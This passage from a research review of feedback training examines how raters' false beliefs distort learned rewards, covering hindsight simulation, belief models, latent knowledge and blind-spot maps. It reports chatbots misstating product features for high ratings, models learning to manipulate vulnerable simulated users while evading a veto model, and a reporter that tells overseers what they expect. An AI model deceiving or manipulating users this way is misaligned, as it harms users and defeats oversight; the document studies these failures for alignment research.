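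Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees enough of the future will choose almost as if they had seen all of it. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the chance of preferring one course of events to another lies within this range:

sigmoid(beta × (true difference in value ± error)), where error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error falls below 1 once the rater sees 21 steps. If γ is 0.99, that takes 458 steps.

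The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the rater follows the Boltzmann formula. It covers only the error from consequences that the rater doesn't see. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also explicitly assumed that people judge past rewards accurately. The theorem doesn't cover inaccurate simulators. The separate argument for using one is that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training gives the chatbot no incentive to influence them.

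That argument is correct but incomplete, because the chatbot can still influence what the user does. If the simulator wrongly treats a cheap television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can get good ratings by recommending that television.

### A chatbot that helps people shop

In the main experiment, a customer chose between three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher. The customer needed a particular feature but couldn't see which versions had it, so had to ask a chatbot. The customer, played by the large model Llama-3.1-70B, talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy and said which store it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two small chatbots and tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 new cases.

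The customer compared the stores right after the conversations with ordinary feedback, but with RLHS first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. True utility measures how well the decision served the customer. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

| Training method | Outcome shown to the simulated customer | Satisfaction | True utility |
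|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would choose the worst chatbot in the table. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on ordinary feedback recommended a $1,010 model and said it had 8K, although the product data did not specify its resolution. The RLHS chatbot correctly recommended a $1,438 model.

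Liang and colleagues then had 200 people play the customer in ten of the test scenarios. Each person talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B by choosing questions from a menu and reading replies prepared in advance. They rated the chatbot out of five, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained without outcomes | Trained with simulated outcomes |
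|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who sent the item back | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The later differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00005 or less for each). This is good evidence that RLHS made the chatbot more useful to shoppers in this task. But the purchases were imaginary, the researchers chose the requirements, and both chatbots had learned from a language model's feedback.

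A separate study compared that model's feedback with people's. In all ten scenarios, the model preferred the same store as most of the 30 participants. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten could still occur if the true rate of agreement were only 80%.

The effects also carried over to other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up claims, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after ordinary training on the shopping task, and rose to 58% after RLHS. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues also report that RLHS did better than ordinary feedback for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

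A rater who sees the simulated outcome of one choice still doesn't see what the alternatives would have led to, so the problem of partial observation remains. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models definitely had them, at $950 and $770, but the RLHS chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have learned that it met the requirement, but not that a cheaper model did too.

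### When the system simulates its own results

Liang and colleagues claim that simulation helps even when the system being trained runs it. They base this on the last row of the first table above, where using the chatbot's own model as the simulator gave a true utility of 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 achieved with the much larger model and far above −0.71.

The shopping task is a favourable test for self-simulation because the simulator mostly has to work out whether a product has a certain feature, and the product data usually include that information. Self-simulation would help much less where the system itself is mistaken. If the confident answer is false but the system is 90% sure that it is true, raters see that answer succeed in nine simulations out of ten and prefer it 78% of the time, compared with 80% without any simulation.

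Even when raters see accurate outcomes, the learner can infer the wrong reward if it uses the wrong formula for their choices. Suppose some financial advice has a 90% chance of gaining the user 1 and a 10% chance of losing them 20, for an average loss of 1.1. A rater who sees one accurately simulated outcome prefers the advice to doing nothing 73% of the time after a gain and almost never after a loss, or 66% of the time overall. Because the learner assigns reward to the advice rather than the outcome, it scores the advice above doing nothing. A rater who saw no outcome but knew the odds would prefer the advice only 25% of the time. Showing the rater many outcomes together would avoid this error, and so would fitting the reward to outcomes instead of advice.

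Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found a related problem in a small language model that predicted how a simulated robot's push would move a cube. At first, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it on comparisons from a judge who knew what had happened and always chose the predicted outcome closer to it. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation it was predicting.

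A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a cube is equally likely to end up on the left or the right, and never ends up in the middle. When it ends up on the right, a judge who compares "left" with "middle" chooses "middle", because the middle is closer to the right. "Middle" therefore wins half its comparisons with either side. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results by giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

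When Shi and colleagues gave the learner the judge's exact rule, it learned from the same comparisons to put at most 1.4 points of probability on outcomes that never occurred. The experiment used one small model and one task, and did not test RLHS. But it gives developers a reason not to train a simulator on ordinary comparisons, and shows that fully informing the judge isn't enough if the learner misunderstands how the judge chooses.

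### Teaching people to choose as the formula assumes

Another way to fix such a mismatch is to change how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had participants compare short paths of a delivery van through a grid, where coins, fuel costs and a destination affected the score. The researchers tried to steer people's choices towards either partial return (the rewards along a path) or regret (the shortfall from the best actions).

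In the first study, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it to choose between paths. The third study changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up to the second study trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a different game.

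The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended formula, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

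Showing the quantities worked well in both directions, but a developer can't do this because it requires the true rewards. Training also worked in the original game. In the new game it had no effect on regret, perhaps because participants were tired. They reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Rewording the question had a clear effect only towards partial return. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the rewording in a game with random teleports, neither new question significantly increased agreement with its intended formula.

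The groups were small, with about 40 people each in the first study and nine or ten in the others. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants from the rewording study and 19 of 49 from the original training study, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. Only one of those 19 came from the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

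Better agreement with a formula usually led to better learned rewards, but people who learned to judge by partial return in the original game produced data that led to worse behaviour than the control group's data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

Raters also need different knowledge for the two formulas. A false belief about the game can still distort a judgement by regret, whereas someone who judges by partial return can ignore everything after the clip. Clips judged by partial return therefore have to be long enough to include the consequences that matter. People may also resist being told to judge by partial return. On a seven-point scale, participants' average agreement with the rule they had learned was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

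Everyone in these studies first learned the game's rewards and rules, so the results show that training can change how people use what they know, but not that it can correct a misconception.

### Help from AI assistants

Some raters have all the evidence but need help understanding it. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways for AI to help. In "rater assistance", a person makes the judgement while an AI system points out flaws or does part of the checking. In "hybridization", people and AI systems judge separately, and the developer uses whichever judgement is likely to be more reliable for each case. Hybridization resembles reliability weighting, except that the AI judge may have knowledge the human raters lack.

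Bridgers and colleagues argue that people and AI systems have different strengths, so a good combination should beat either alone. They also warn that people may trust an assistant too much or too little. A rater who accepts an AI critic's verdict without checking it adds nothing to it, and one who ignores a correct criticism still lacks the information it contained.

The 2026 study of confirmation bias gives reason for caution. It found that earlier successes probably depended partly on knowledge the AI models lacked. In its two new experiments, participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the simple oversight methods tested gave no overall advantage. In the main experiment, people in both groups researched online and became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

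This result shows that access to more information can strengthen a false belief, though it concerns a few simple methods and doesn't rule out better assistants. A developer should therefore test whether assistance makes raters more accurate, particularly on answers the model gets wrong, and whether assisted raters do better than they would by always trusting the model.

A commenter on the proposal by Bridgers and colleagues objected to the aim of making people more accurate. The commenter argued that people's conclusions change with what they have read and how someone frames an argument, so developers should learn values in a way that allows for inconsistency. The commenter added that a good enough AI could predict what a human committee would decide. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the AI had learned the right values and predicted them correctly. That seems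 right, and it applies to belief models too, for the reasons Christiano gives.

### Correcting the examples instead

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, leave the raters as they are and use their comparisons to revise the model's training examples. Before feedback training, developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers, which may contain errors. In iterative label refinement, this model writes an alternative to each example, and a rater compares the two. If the rater prefers the alternative, it replaces the example. The developer then trains a new model on the revised examples and repeats the process.

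Ye and colleagues simulated unreliable supervision by having smaller models write the examples and make the comparisons for larger ones. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. DPO improved the model little or not at all beyond imitating the examples, and sometimes made it worse. Iterative label refinement improved the model more than DPO did in all four combinations of task and model size. It also did better than DPO on a general instruction-following task in which people wrote the examples and made the comparisons under time pressure.

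Ye and colleagues trace the failure of DPO to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the model learns to exploit the raters' mistakes. A strong penalty keeps the model too close to its starting point for DPO to undo the errors it learned from the examples. When they replaced the unreliable comparisons with ones based on the correct answers, DPO did improve the model.

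Refinement probably copes better because the larger model was more accurate than the examples it had learned from, so its alternatives were often improvements. A mistaken comparison also does limited damage, since it only swaps one plausible answer for another. But the method has no way to find the truth independently of the raters. If raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct one 80% of the time, 80% of such comparisons will put the false answer into the training examples or leave it there.

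### Choosing between the two approaches

It makes sense to inform raters when the missing fact is easy to show and understand. In the CUDA example, adding a line to the log that records whether error messages were on would remove an ambiguity that even a perfect belief model can't resolve, and the developer wouldn't have to estimate anybody's beliefs.

Modelling is more useful for comparisons that a developer has already collected. The raters may no longer be available, but the developer may still know what was on their screens. Modelling can also help when a fact is discovered only after the rating, since the learner can use that fact to score the answer even though the rater never knew it.

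Informing every rater often takes too long to be practical. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students had ten minutes to check each program. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons between two programs would take more than 3,000 hours, and raters would still miss some of the errors.

Expertise is harder to supply. A rater who can't follow a proof gains little from seeing more of it, and a wrong proof may have no visible consequences that the developer could simulate for them. An expert can tell the rater that line 40 fails, but then the developer might as well train on the expert's judgement. If no expert can check the proof, the developer has nothing to tell the rater. The developer can still try to infer what raters value from easier proofs, as Lang and Forré propose, but someone or something must still determine whether the hard proof is correct.

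Some outcomes, such as the effects of career advice, are also years away. A simulation is quicker but can be wrong. For forecasting, *Future-as-Label* (2026) instead trains on past events whose outcomes are now known, hiding everything that happened after the forecast date. This gives real outcomes without the wait. The method works less well for advice, because the historical record shows what people did, not what would have happened if they had followed a new suggestion.

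A developer could also use a small number of informed judgements to build a belief model for the rest. In the example of the confident answer, raters who don't know whether it is true choose as if its advantage were 1.4. Suppose the same raters also compare the answers after learning the truth, and their choices imply an advantage of 1.8 when the confident answer is true and −2.2 when it is false. If p is how sure they were beforehand, then:

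1.8 × p − 2.2 × (1 − p) = 1.4

This gives p = 0.9, the belief that the learner in the first section had to know in advance. Liang and colleagues collected ratings before and after people learned the outcome, which is a step towards such data, although they didn't use the ratings to estimate beliefs.

The estimate would apply only to questions on which raters hold similar beliefs, and it assumes that learning the truth changes only those beliefs. Raters might also judge an answer more harshly because it misled them. Where the estimate holds, the developer could reserve the expensive checks for the kinds of question on which raters are most often confidently wrong.

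## What the proposals inherit and which obstacles are new

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) were inferring false beliefs from behaviour by 2011, long before developers trained chatbots on human ratings. The table pairs each belief model for feedback training with its closest counterpart in IRL.

| Proposal | Closest earlier work | What changed | Do the authors cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
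| *When Your AIs Deceive You* | Baker and colleagues; Evans and colleagues | The person judges records of behaviour instead of acting, and the learner knows the person's belief in advance | Evans, but only as evidence that people do not follow the Boltzmann formula; Baker, no |
| Lang and Forré | Gong and Zhang | Beliefs concern features of the behaviour, and a language model may supply them | No |
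| *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* | Reddy and colleagues; Gong and Zhang | The learner fits what the rater expects after each clip, without fitting the dynamics the rater has in mind | Yes, both |
| Dandekar and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues; Gong and Zhang | The belief concerns how well the system will behave after training | Yes, both |
| Shaheen and colleagues | Gong and Zhang | A randomised trial tests whether beliefs affect feedback | Yu Zhang co-wrote both papers |

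Reliability weighting and hindsight feedback are not in the table because neither infers what a rater believed.

### Old ideas and new ones

A missing citation doesn't always mean the authors were unaware of earlier work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* does not cite the Lunar Lander study, though Anca Dragan co-wrote both. Stuart Russell, another of the paper's authors, published the first IRL algorithms with Andrew Ng.

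The paper acknowledges that its choice formula is a case of the general one by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, which needs a rule for translating each option into the behaviour the person has in mind. The paper extends that work by using the rater's belief as the rule. Interpreting someone's choices through their beliefs about hidden events is closer to a rediscovery, since the food-truck model did the same. The theorems are new. Baker and Evans and their colleagues calculated which explanations were most probable, given some starting assumptions, but did not work out which differences in value would stay hidden however much behaviour they saw.

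Lang and Forré contrast their approach, which models people's beliefs about what an AI system did, with earlier research that models people's actions or choices. The contrast is slightly overstated, since GeReL had already inferred what raters believed about a robot, though it needed a small, fully specified world. Taking beliefs from a language model's activations has no obvious precedent in inverse reinforcement learning.

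Marklund and Van Roy are the most explicit about what they inherit. They credit Baker, Evans, Reddy and Shah with trying to separate goals from beliefs, and suggest comparing their own formula with Gong and Zhang's on ratings. They also point to a much older source, Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, which describes a person's goals by a utility function and their beliefs by probabilities.

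Dandekar and colleagues say they add beliefs about the system's capabilities to earlier work on beliefs about dynamics, but the two are less distinct than this suggests. Gong and Zhang's vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, which is a limit on its capabilities. In Dandekar and colleagues' own simulation, a less able agent sometimes moves at random, and a perfect agent on a slippery floor would behave the same way. Their more original point is that the system's ability depends on the training, and so partly on the ratings themselves. This led them to ask what a rater ought to believe, a question that doesn't arise in IRL, where the demonstrator's belief is just something to find out.

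Shaheen and colleagues test whether feedback reflects people's beliefs about dynamics, as Gong and Zhang's method assumes. They note that researchers had long suspected this but had mostly assumed it rather than tested it. Gong and Zhang's small coffee-robot study gave some support, but the randomised trial by Shaheen and colleagues is much stronger evidence.

The methods therefore have a longer history than their recent dates suggest. Their difficulties may be old or new, depending on how rating language models differs from the settings IRL researchers studied.

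### Training can change the beliefs being modelled

In the food-truck experiments, the observer worked out the student's beliefs after the student had walked, so the observer had no influence on the walk. But a rater's belief about an answer comes largely from the answer itself, and training determines which answers the rater will see next.

The confident answer from the first section is better than the hedged answer by 1.8 if true and worse by 2.2 if false. The learner inferred these values from raters who were 90% and 50% sure the answer was true. Suppose training now produces a more assured wording that raises their confidence to 97% and 85%. The raters then expect advantages of 1.68 and 1.2. A learner that still assumes 90% and 50% solves the same two equations and infers that the answer is better by 1.8 if true and by 0.6 if false. It now scores the false answer above the hedged one,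 so the next round of training will favour the new wording.

A belief model can therefore go out of date because of the training it was meant to improve. These errors won't average out, because training favours whichever wordings the belief model fails to allow for. The developer could measure raters' beliefs again after each round. It could also infer the raters' values once, before training, and then use those values to score new outputs by what is true of the outputs. Persuasive wording would then not raise the score, but the learner would need a way to find out what is true.

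Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far this kind of influence can go. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users. To produce the feedback, they told another language model to put itself in the user's place and score each response out of ten. In one setting, where users asked what they should do, a third model predicted whether the user would go on to do something harmful.

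The share of harmful conversations rose sharply during training. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Williams and colleagues warn that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may not detect this behaviour.

A belief model of the average user could easily miss this manipulation too. If the manipulation raised the vulnerable users' confidence in a false claim from 50% to 95%, the average across all users would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

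The users were simulated, and the experimenters had made some of them exploitable, so the study shows what training can find but not how many real users are vulnerable. Such results can also depend heavily on the set-up, as Chandna and colleagues found when they examined the story task in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Later evidence from real people also supports this. In the 2025 shopping study, 200 people gave similar ratings to a misleading chatbot and a more honest one until they learned what they had bought.

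Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed the closest case in IRL, a demonstrator who is still learning. That person's beliefs also change during the process, but through their own experience, and the IRL algorithm gains nothing by pushing the demonstrator towards a particular mistake. Feedback training can reward a language model for pushing raters towards such a mistake, so this obstacle is largely new.

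### Text has no agreed list of states

IRL experiments usually begin with a complete description of a small world. For example, the campus with two parking spots and up to three different food trucks has only 13 possible arrangements, including those with empty spots, so a belief is a list of 13 probabilities. By contrast, an answer of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could take about 10^470 forms.

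The main difficulty with text is the lack of an agreed account of what the rater's beliefs are about. Someone judging an essay on a medical treatment may have beliefs about whether its claims are true, how good its sources are, and what a patient will do after reading it, and nobody has a list of these that is known to be complete. The number of possibilities is a lesser difficulty, because neural networks often deal with enormous sets of them. Reddy and colleagues also avoided listing every position of the lunar lander by comparing a limited set of possible versions of the physics.

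Lang and Forré model beliefs about features for this reason, but they admit they have no explicit list of the features people use. Their idea of covering is meant to make a list unnecessary, because it is enough that the rater's features could be expressed as weighted sums of the language model's features.

They also suggest testing this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that interpretability researchers use to break a model's activations down into features that people can often understand. A developer could train one on the original language model and apply it to the copy that is supposed to think like a rater. If the copy works as intended, the readable features should show the rater's mistakes.

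The theory also adds up the values of separate features, but the value of one feature can depend on another. Suppose a detailed explanation adds 1 to the value of a correct answer but subtracts 1 from the value of a wrong one, because it makes the mistake more convincing. No single value for detail fits both cases. The developer could add a feature for "detailed and wrong", but would then need to know how raters perceived that combination. Lang and Forré leave such extensions to future work.

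Researchers have always had to decide what a demonstrator's beliefs might be about, so the proposals inherit this obstacle. In a grid, researchers could choose sensibly by looking at the map, but the obstacle is far more serious for text.

### A few judgements from each of many people

In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, 1,396 people gave 29,347 ratings, or about 21 each, which is very few for estimating an individual's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons from one simulated person to recover a reward for a grid of 25 cells. Their learner had to estimate 25 rewards and 25 expectations, so it used about 300 comparisons per unknown.

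Developers therefore combine the judgements of many people, which can lose information that a belief model needs. Suppose half the raters are 90% sure that the confident answer is correct and the other half are only 10% sure. The first group expects it to be better by 1.4 and picks it 80% of the time. The second expects it to be worse by 1.8 and picks it 14% of the time.

If the data show which group each rating came from, the learner has two equations and can recover the true advantages, 1.8 and −2.2. If it has only the combined figure of 47% and an average belief of 50%, it has one equation. It can then infer that the two advantages add up to about −0.2, but not whether raters prefer true answers or false ones, because an advantage of −2 if the answer is true and 1.8 if it is false would fit as well as the reverse.

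Using the average belief also introduces a small error, since raters who really were 50% sure would pick the answer 45% of the time. Losing the second equation matters much more, because differences between people's beliefs, though a nuisance for ordinary feedback training, are among the best sources of information for a learner that models beliefs.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* avoids this by assuming a single rater whose values never change. It argues that this can be reasonable when raters follow a written standard, such as a developer's specification of how its model should behave. A shared standard may well make raters apply similar values, but it doesn't give them the same knowledge.

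Some remedies are straightforward. A developer can record who made each judgement, group raters by training or experience, and give everyone some of the same questions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* requires the probabilities that a particular rater assigns, but a developer could estimate them for a group whose members know roughly the same things. Gong and Zhang also combined the ratings of 12 people at a time, so having to work with groups instead of individual raters is not a new problem.

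*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes a more radical change: learning what each user prefers instead of averaging across users. A person who talks to a chatbot every day could eventually supply far more evidence than a paid rater who answers 21 questions. Much of that evidence would be indirect, since people rarely rate the replies they receive, and the method would still have to separate what the person wants from what they believe.

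### When nobody knows the right answer

IRL researchers usually knew the facts that their demonstrators got wrong. Baker and colleagues decided where the trucks were, and Reddy and colleagues had the code that determined how the lander moved, so they could infer a person's belief and compare it with the truth. When no available expert can check a proof, the developer doesn't know whether it is correct either, and so can't make that comparison.

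The developer can still ask raters how sure they are and use their replies to test the belief model. But knowing that a rater is 90% sure of an answer is not enough to decide how to score it. If the confident answer has an advantage of 1.8 when true and −2.2 when false, it deserves the higher score only if its chance of being true is above 55%. Suppose that on questions with known answers, raters who are 90% sure are right 60% of the time. If the same rate held for the new answer, its expected advantage would be 0.2. If the rate were 50% for harder questions, the expected advantage would be −0.2. The developer can't check which rate applies to questions that nobody can answer.

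An AI system might know the answer even when people do not, and getting it to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an AI system that learns to predict what the cameras in a guarded diamond vault will show. A thief could replace the diamond with a picture that looks the same on camera. The system may represent the theft internally, since that could help it predict other footage, but people who see only the video would think the diamond was safe.

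The obvious solution is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. The difficulty is that two very different reporters can pass this training:

- A direct translator finds out what the system knows about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would think and reports that.

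The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people are right. When the thief leaves a convincing picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The developer wants the translator, but the training examples don't distinguish between the two.

Mistakes in the training examples make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 200 of them wrong. A perfect translator would match 98% of their answers, while a perfect simulator would match all of them, including the mistakes, so training would favour the simulator. More careful people would make fewer mistakes, but a capable system could learn to predict what they think too.

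A belief model is a kind of human simulator. Lang and Forré want to build one deliberately, using a copy of the language model to represent what the rater believes. Their procedure has an advantage because it doesn't rely on rewarding the original model for matching people's answers to train it to report the truth.

But this helps only if the reward probe, once moved to the original, picks out what the original takes to be true. If it picks out what a typical rater would think, the latent-knowledge problem remains in another form. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a related trade-off. If raters could question the AI system about what happened, developers might not need to model the raters' beliefs, but they would have to understand the system's beliefs and translate them into terms people use.

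Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that predict whether a statement is true, sometimes even when the model's output is false. Lang and Forré find this somewhat encouraging, though they note that other researchers interpret such findings differently. Researchers need statements whose truth they already know to test such a direction, so the tests can't easily show whether the direction tracks the truth or what a well-informed person would believe.

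The original model also has to be capable enough to know the answer, as Lang and Forré assume it is. The developer doesn't need the model's latent knowledge when a task allows an independent check, as when a computer verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most advice, research plans and essays can't be written as formal proofs, and the lack of an independent check for them is the most serious new obstacle to belief modelling. The IRL methods had to separate two unknowns, what a person wanted and what the person believed, but here the truth is also unknown.

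### When the rater is a program

Many of the judgements used in feedback training now come from software. A language model may judge outputs against written principles or a rubric (a list of criteria), and other software can test programs or compare mathematical answers with known solutions. Simulated demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning mostly served to test methods before people tried them, whereas a simulated rater's judgements may shape the final system.

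Automatic checks also cover only part of what a system did. If a program has to handle ten kinds of input and the tests cover two, a program that handles only those two gets full marks. Wen and colleagues used this kind of reward when they checked only the two simplest tests. The mathematics of partial observation still applies, even though tests have no beliefs, if the learner treats a pass as proof that the whole program works. The developer can at least read the tests and see exactly what they leave out.

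Language models used as raters are harder to inspect than a set of tests but much easier to study than people. A developer can ask a model for thousands of judgements, or repeat a question after adding a missing source and see how its preference changes. This would largely remove the shortage of data from each rater. Using language models as raters also offers a simple way to try Lang and Forré's proposal. If the rater is a model that did not see the source, the developer doesn't have to adapt a copy to imitate it, because the same model given the same incomplete input already has exactly the rater's beliefs. The developer could fit the reward probe to that model and then give it the source before scoring. Lang and Forré recommend starting with cases like this, where the rater lacks information but would understand it.

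Such an experiment would show whether the method can recover the model's values, but the developer usually wants to know what people value. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from people's written critiques, warns that the criteria these models learn may reflect biases or limitations in the human feedback. If people prefer the false confident answer 80% of the time, a model trained on their choices may do the same. Asking the model 10,000 times would measure that preference to within about one percentage point, but would not show that it came from a misconception. To correct for the misconception, the developer would have to model the beliefs of the people who gave the original feedback.

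Adding another language model to catch mistakes doesn't always help either. Williams and colleagues used one to veto problematic conversations during training. This sometimes failed, and sometimes led to manipulation that was harder to detect, probably because the veto removes the obvious cases while training still rewards whatever gets past it.

Using software as the rater therefore makes the rater's beliefs easier to measure but whose values the learner is inferring less clear. This problem has no close counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning, where the demonstrator was the person whose wishes mattered.

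### Could a system exploit a map of people's blind spots?

A belief model describes where people are likely to be wrong, and that information could help someone mislead them. In the example of the four answers, Lang and Forré's method would give the wrong but clear proof a true value of 1 and a perceived value of 4.6. The difference of 3.6 is how much the proof gains from the rater's mistake. A system trained to maximize this difference would learn to produce convincing errors.

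*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* supports building personal preference models but warns that they could be used to manipulate people. Advertising and propaganda have to appeal to many people at once, whereas a system that knew an individual's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the argument most likely to work on that person. Over time it might also shift what the person wants in a direction that suits the system or its owner, while appearing only to follow the person's wishes.

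The usual reply is that capable systems will learn people's blind spots anyway. The study by Williams and colleagues supports this, because their models learned whom to manipulate from the conversations and ratings, without being told which users were vulnerable or why. Anyone with access to a capable model can also try Lang and Forré's simplest way of building a belief model, which is to prompt a language model to think like a typical rater.

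The reply is incomplete because, although training on exploitable feedback teaches a system about people's weaknesses, a system trained on corrected feedback might learn less about them. A separate belief model would also be easier to copy or misuse than knowledge spread through a network's weights.

Developers could instead try to keep AI systems from learning much about people. A system that knows little about human psychology is less likely to be good at manipulation. But this approach would rule out close human oversight, because a system that has to satisfy its overseers will tend to learn what satisfies them. The system would also be bad at many useful tasks. The approach is more realistic for a system that designs engine parts than for one that answers medical questions.

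The same map also has a protective use, because a developer who knows that the rater overvalues the clear proof by 3.6 can send the proof to an expert before using the rating. The risk seems to depend mostly on how the developer uses the difference between apparent and true value. The difference helps in deciding what to check, but it is dangerous to have a system maximise it. This danger is a reason to restrict access to belief models and keep them separate from the system being trained, but not a strong reason to avoid building them.

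### From research to developers

None of the five papers in the table reports training a deployed language model. The experiments used simulated raters, small grids and driving clips. *When Your AIs Deceive You* also expresses the hope that developers will respond to its results in a simpler way, by making sure raters can see everything the system does.

Google's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a related kind of measurement, building on tests in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The new experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Some of the participants' decisions had real stakes.

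These experiments evaluate a model's effects on people. They do not use people's beliefs to correct the feedback that trains the model, but they collect much of the evidence such a correction would need. Ordinary ratings record whether someone liked an answer, but not whether it made them more confident of something false. The researchers also examined which tactics were correlated with changes in belief. A belief model could use results like these to estimate how much more confident a particular tactic makes a rater, provided paid raters respond to it as the participants did.
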